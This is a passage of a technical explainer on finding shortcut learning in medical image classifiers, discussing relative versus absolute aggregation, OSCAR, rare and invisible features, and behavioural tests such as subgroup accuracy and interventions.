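An analyst can combine the tables for single images in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a region's score over only the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the region as zero where it is absent. In one of Hinns and Martens's examples, the relative score was 0.0135 for a watermark and 0.0051 for a zebra's mane. If the watermark appeared in only 10 of 1,000 images, its absolute score would fall to 0.000135, far below that of a mane visible in most of them. For rare features, the analyst therefore needs both the relative score and the number of images used to calculate it.

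To test how sensitive the tables are, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks on varying shares of the zebra images. The tables clearly showed the networks' reliance on the watermark once it appeared on 15% of the zebra images, or about 7.5% of all the training images. Accuracy was a much weaker signal, since even with 25% of the zebra images marked, it differed by only 3.6 percentage points between watermarked and clean test images.

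The 15% figure applies to the training images, though, and is little guide to how rare a feature can be in the probe set. Hinns and Martens calculated the tables from test images that all had watermarks, and they included watermarks in the segmentation program's instructions. On an ordinary probe set, the program would have to find the few affected images, and someone would have to include the feature in its instructions. The experiment also used everyday photographs, and a mane is easier to outline than the edge of a regression structure.

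### Features people cannot see

Some shortcuts have no visible shape, such as slight differences between scanners in noise, sharpness and contrast, which can affect the whole image. If a hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients, a classifier can learn to treat these features of that scanner's images as a sign of disease. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. An expert who lists the concepts she can see would not include scanner type.

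The analyst can add scanner type to her list if the image files record it, since the labels for a CAV don't have to come from looking at the picture. But TCAV may miss a feature even when it is on the list, as it missed the blurred background when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it. The heatmaps also did badly on the blur. On hand X-rays, their similarity to the correct answer was 0.13–0.21 for the blur, compared with 0.65–0.81 for the tag.

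Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which experts could see no sign of it. If race is correlated with a diagnosis in the training data, perhaps because some patients reach a specialist later than others, a classifier could use these hidden signs as a shortcut.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that can be used to look for such shortcuts without a visible cue. It uses the same three networks and the same kind of correlation as the later work on shortcut groups, but first combines the images by taking each region's median importance rank over the whole test set.

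The researchers tested it on celebrity portraits (CelebA), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and brain scans (ADNI). The attribute was always sex or gender, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about race or scanners. For the X-rays, they trained the classifier on 10,000 images in which almost all those showing fluid around the lung came from women and almost all the others came from men. The correlation between the classifier and the network that predicts sex was then 0.76–0.92, depending on the type of network and how they divided the image. It fell towards zero as they balanced the training data. For the brain scans, where the task was to detect Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89.

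OSCAR located the shortcut more precisely in some datasets than in others. In the portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair, it highlighted the lower part of the face. In the chest X-rays, the evidence was spread over much of the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be responsible, but warn that the network's behaviour may not match such human explanations. In the brain scans, OSCAR highlighted regions that could plausibly differ between men and women.

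A diffuse map is hard to use for correcting a network. When the researchers reduced the weight of the shortcut regions, one network's accuracy on the portraits rose from 21% to 75% for the group it had classified least accurately. On chest X-rays, the same correction raised accuracy for that group from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% in another.

A classifier can also contain information about sex without relying on it. A linear probe predicted sex from the activations with an AUC of 0.924 in the most biased X-ray classifier and 0.909 in the balanced one, although the balanced one treated the groups much more equally. Being able to predict race from a classifier's activations would therefore not prove that race affects its diagnoses.

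Like the later method, OSCAR needs a label for the attribute. It also needs the images to line up, so that the same region shows the same part of the body in every image. Chest X-rays roughly meet this requirement, but mole photographs do not. Since OSCAR combines the whole test set into one ranking, it can miss a shortcut that the classifier uses for only a few patients.

### Features absent from the probe set

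A feature in one image out of 200 is easy to miss when choosing a probe set. The chance that 100 random images include none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

or about 61%. The analyst would need about 600 images for a 95% chance of including even one. To have 20 on average, which would still leave a wide margin of error, she would need 4,000.

Other features would still be missing if more images were added from the same source. A hospital may have removed blurred photographs from its archive, or a new clinic may use a sticker that no earlier clinic used. If a feature appears in none of the images, its presence scores and contributions will be close to zero, even if the classifier would respond strongly to it.

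Concept sensitivity can sometimes reveal a feature that is absent from the dataset, because the examples used to compute the concept activation vector (CAV) can come from elsewhere. But if a neuron activates only when the signal from a sticker exceeds a threshold, its gradient on images without stickers is zero, and the classifier will appear insensitive to them.

### When the summary matches a medical textbook

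A classifier can use the veil, irregular streaks and an atypical network and still use a shortcut, so a summary that ranks these signs at the top does not rule one out. Hinns and Martens's networks continued to rely on the zebras' eyes while learning to use the watermark. The summary is also likely to look clinical if the list of concepts consists of clinical signs.

Agreement would be strong evidence only if faulty classifiers rarely produced it. Suppose 30% of classifiers have a hidden shortcut, and the summary matches the textbook for 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the faulty ones. After a match, the probability of a hidden shortcut is

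$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.28$$

The probability was 30% before the analyst looked, so she has learned almost nothing. A mismatch would raise it to 46%. These percentages are invented, but Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between the clinical concept scores of faulty and sound networks, which suggests that the first two percentages may be similar in practice.

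### Tests that do not depend on the list

To look for faults that the summary misses, an analyst can measure the classifier's behaviour directly. The most useful test depends on why the summary would miss the relevant feature.

| Reason the feature is hidden | Useful test | What the test can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | Accuracy on data from another hospital | A shortcut common to both hospitals |
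| Rare | Adding the feature to many images | A feature nobody has thought of |
| Invisible | Accuracy by sex, race, age and scanner | Groups that the records do not identify |
| Absent from the probe set | New images from the clinics that will use the classifier | Features that appear only later |

Measuring accuracy separately for each patient group can reveal a shortcut that overall accuracy may hide, even if nobody knows what the shortcut looks like. In Achara and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, men with fluid around the lung and women without it made up only 50 of the 10,000 training images. On test images with the same mix, misclassifying all of these patients would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. The analyst should therefore test on enough patients from each combination of group and diagnosis, and report the lowest accuracy as well as the average.

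Data from another hospital can reveal shortcuts that nobody has named or labelled. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that held-out images from the original source often share its misleading associations. At another hospital, an association such as the one between scanner and diagnosis may be weaker or reversed. A fall in accuracy there doesn't identify the cause, because the patients may also differ. Accuracy can also stay steady when the classifier relies on a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as chest drains.

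Interventions are the best way to study rare features. If ink has an effect of 1.0 per image but appears in only ten of 1,000 images, it changes the mean by 0.01, whereas adding ink to all 1,000 changes the mean by 1.0. The analyst can use the same method to calculate Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score for any artefact she can draw, and she needs only the classifier's outputs.

Some interventions don't require her to suspect a particular object. For example, she can rotate the images, or repeat the small changes from the stability check, and record how many diagnoses change. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), attribution methods can miss a classifier's sensitivity to geometric transformations. A heatmap may correctly highlight the mole before and after a rotation, even though the diagnosis changes from melanoma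 to naevus.
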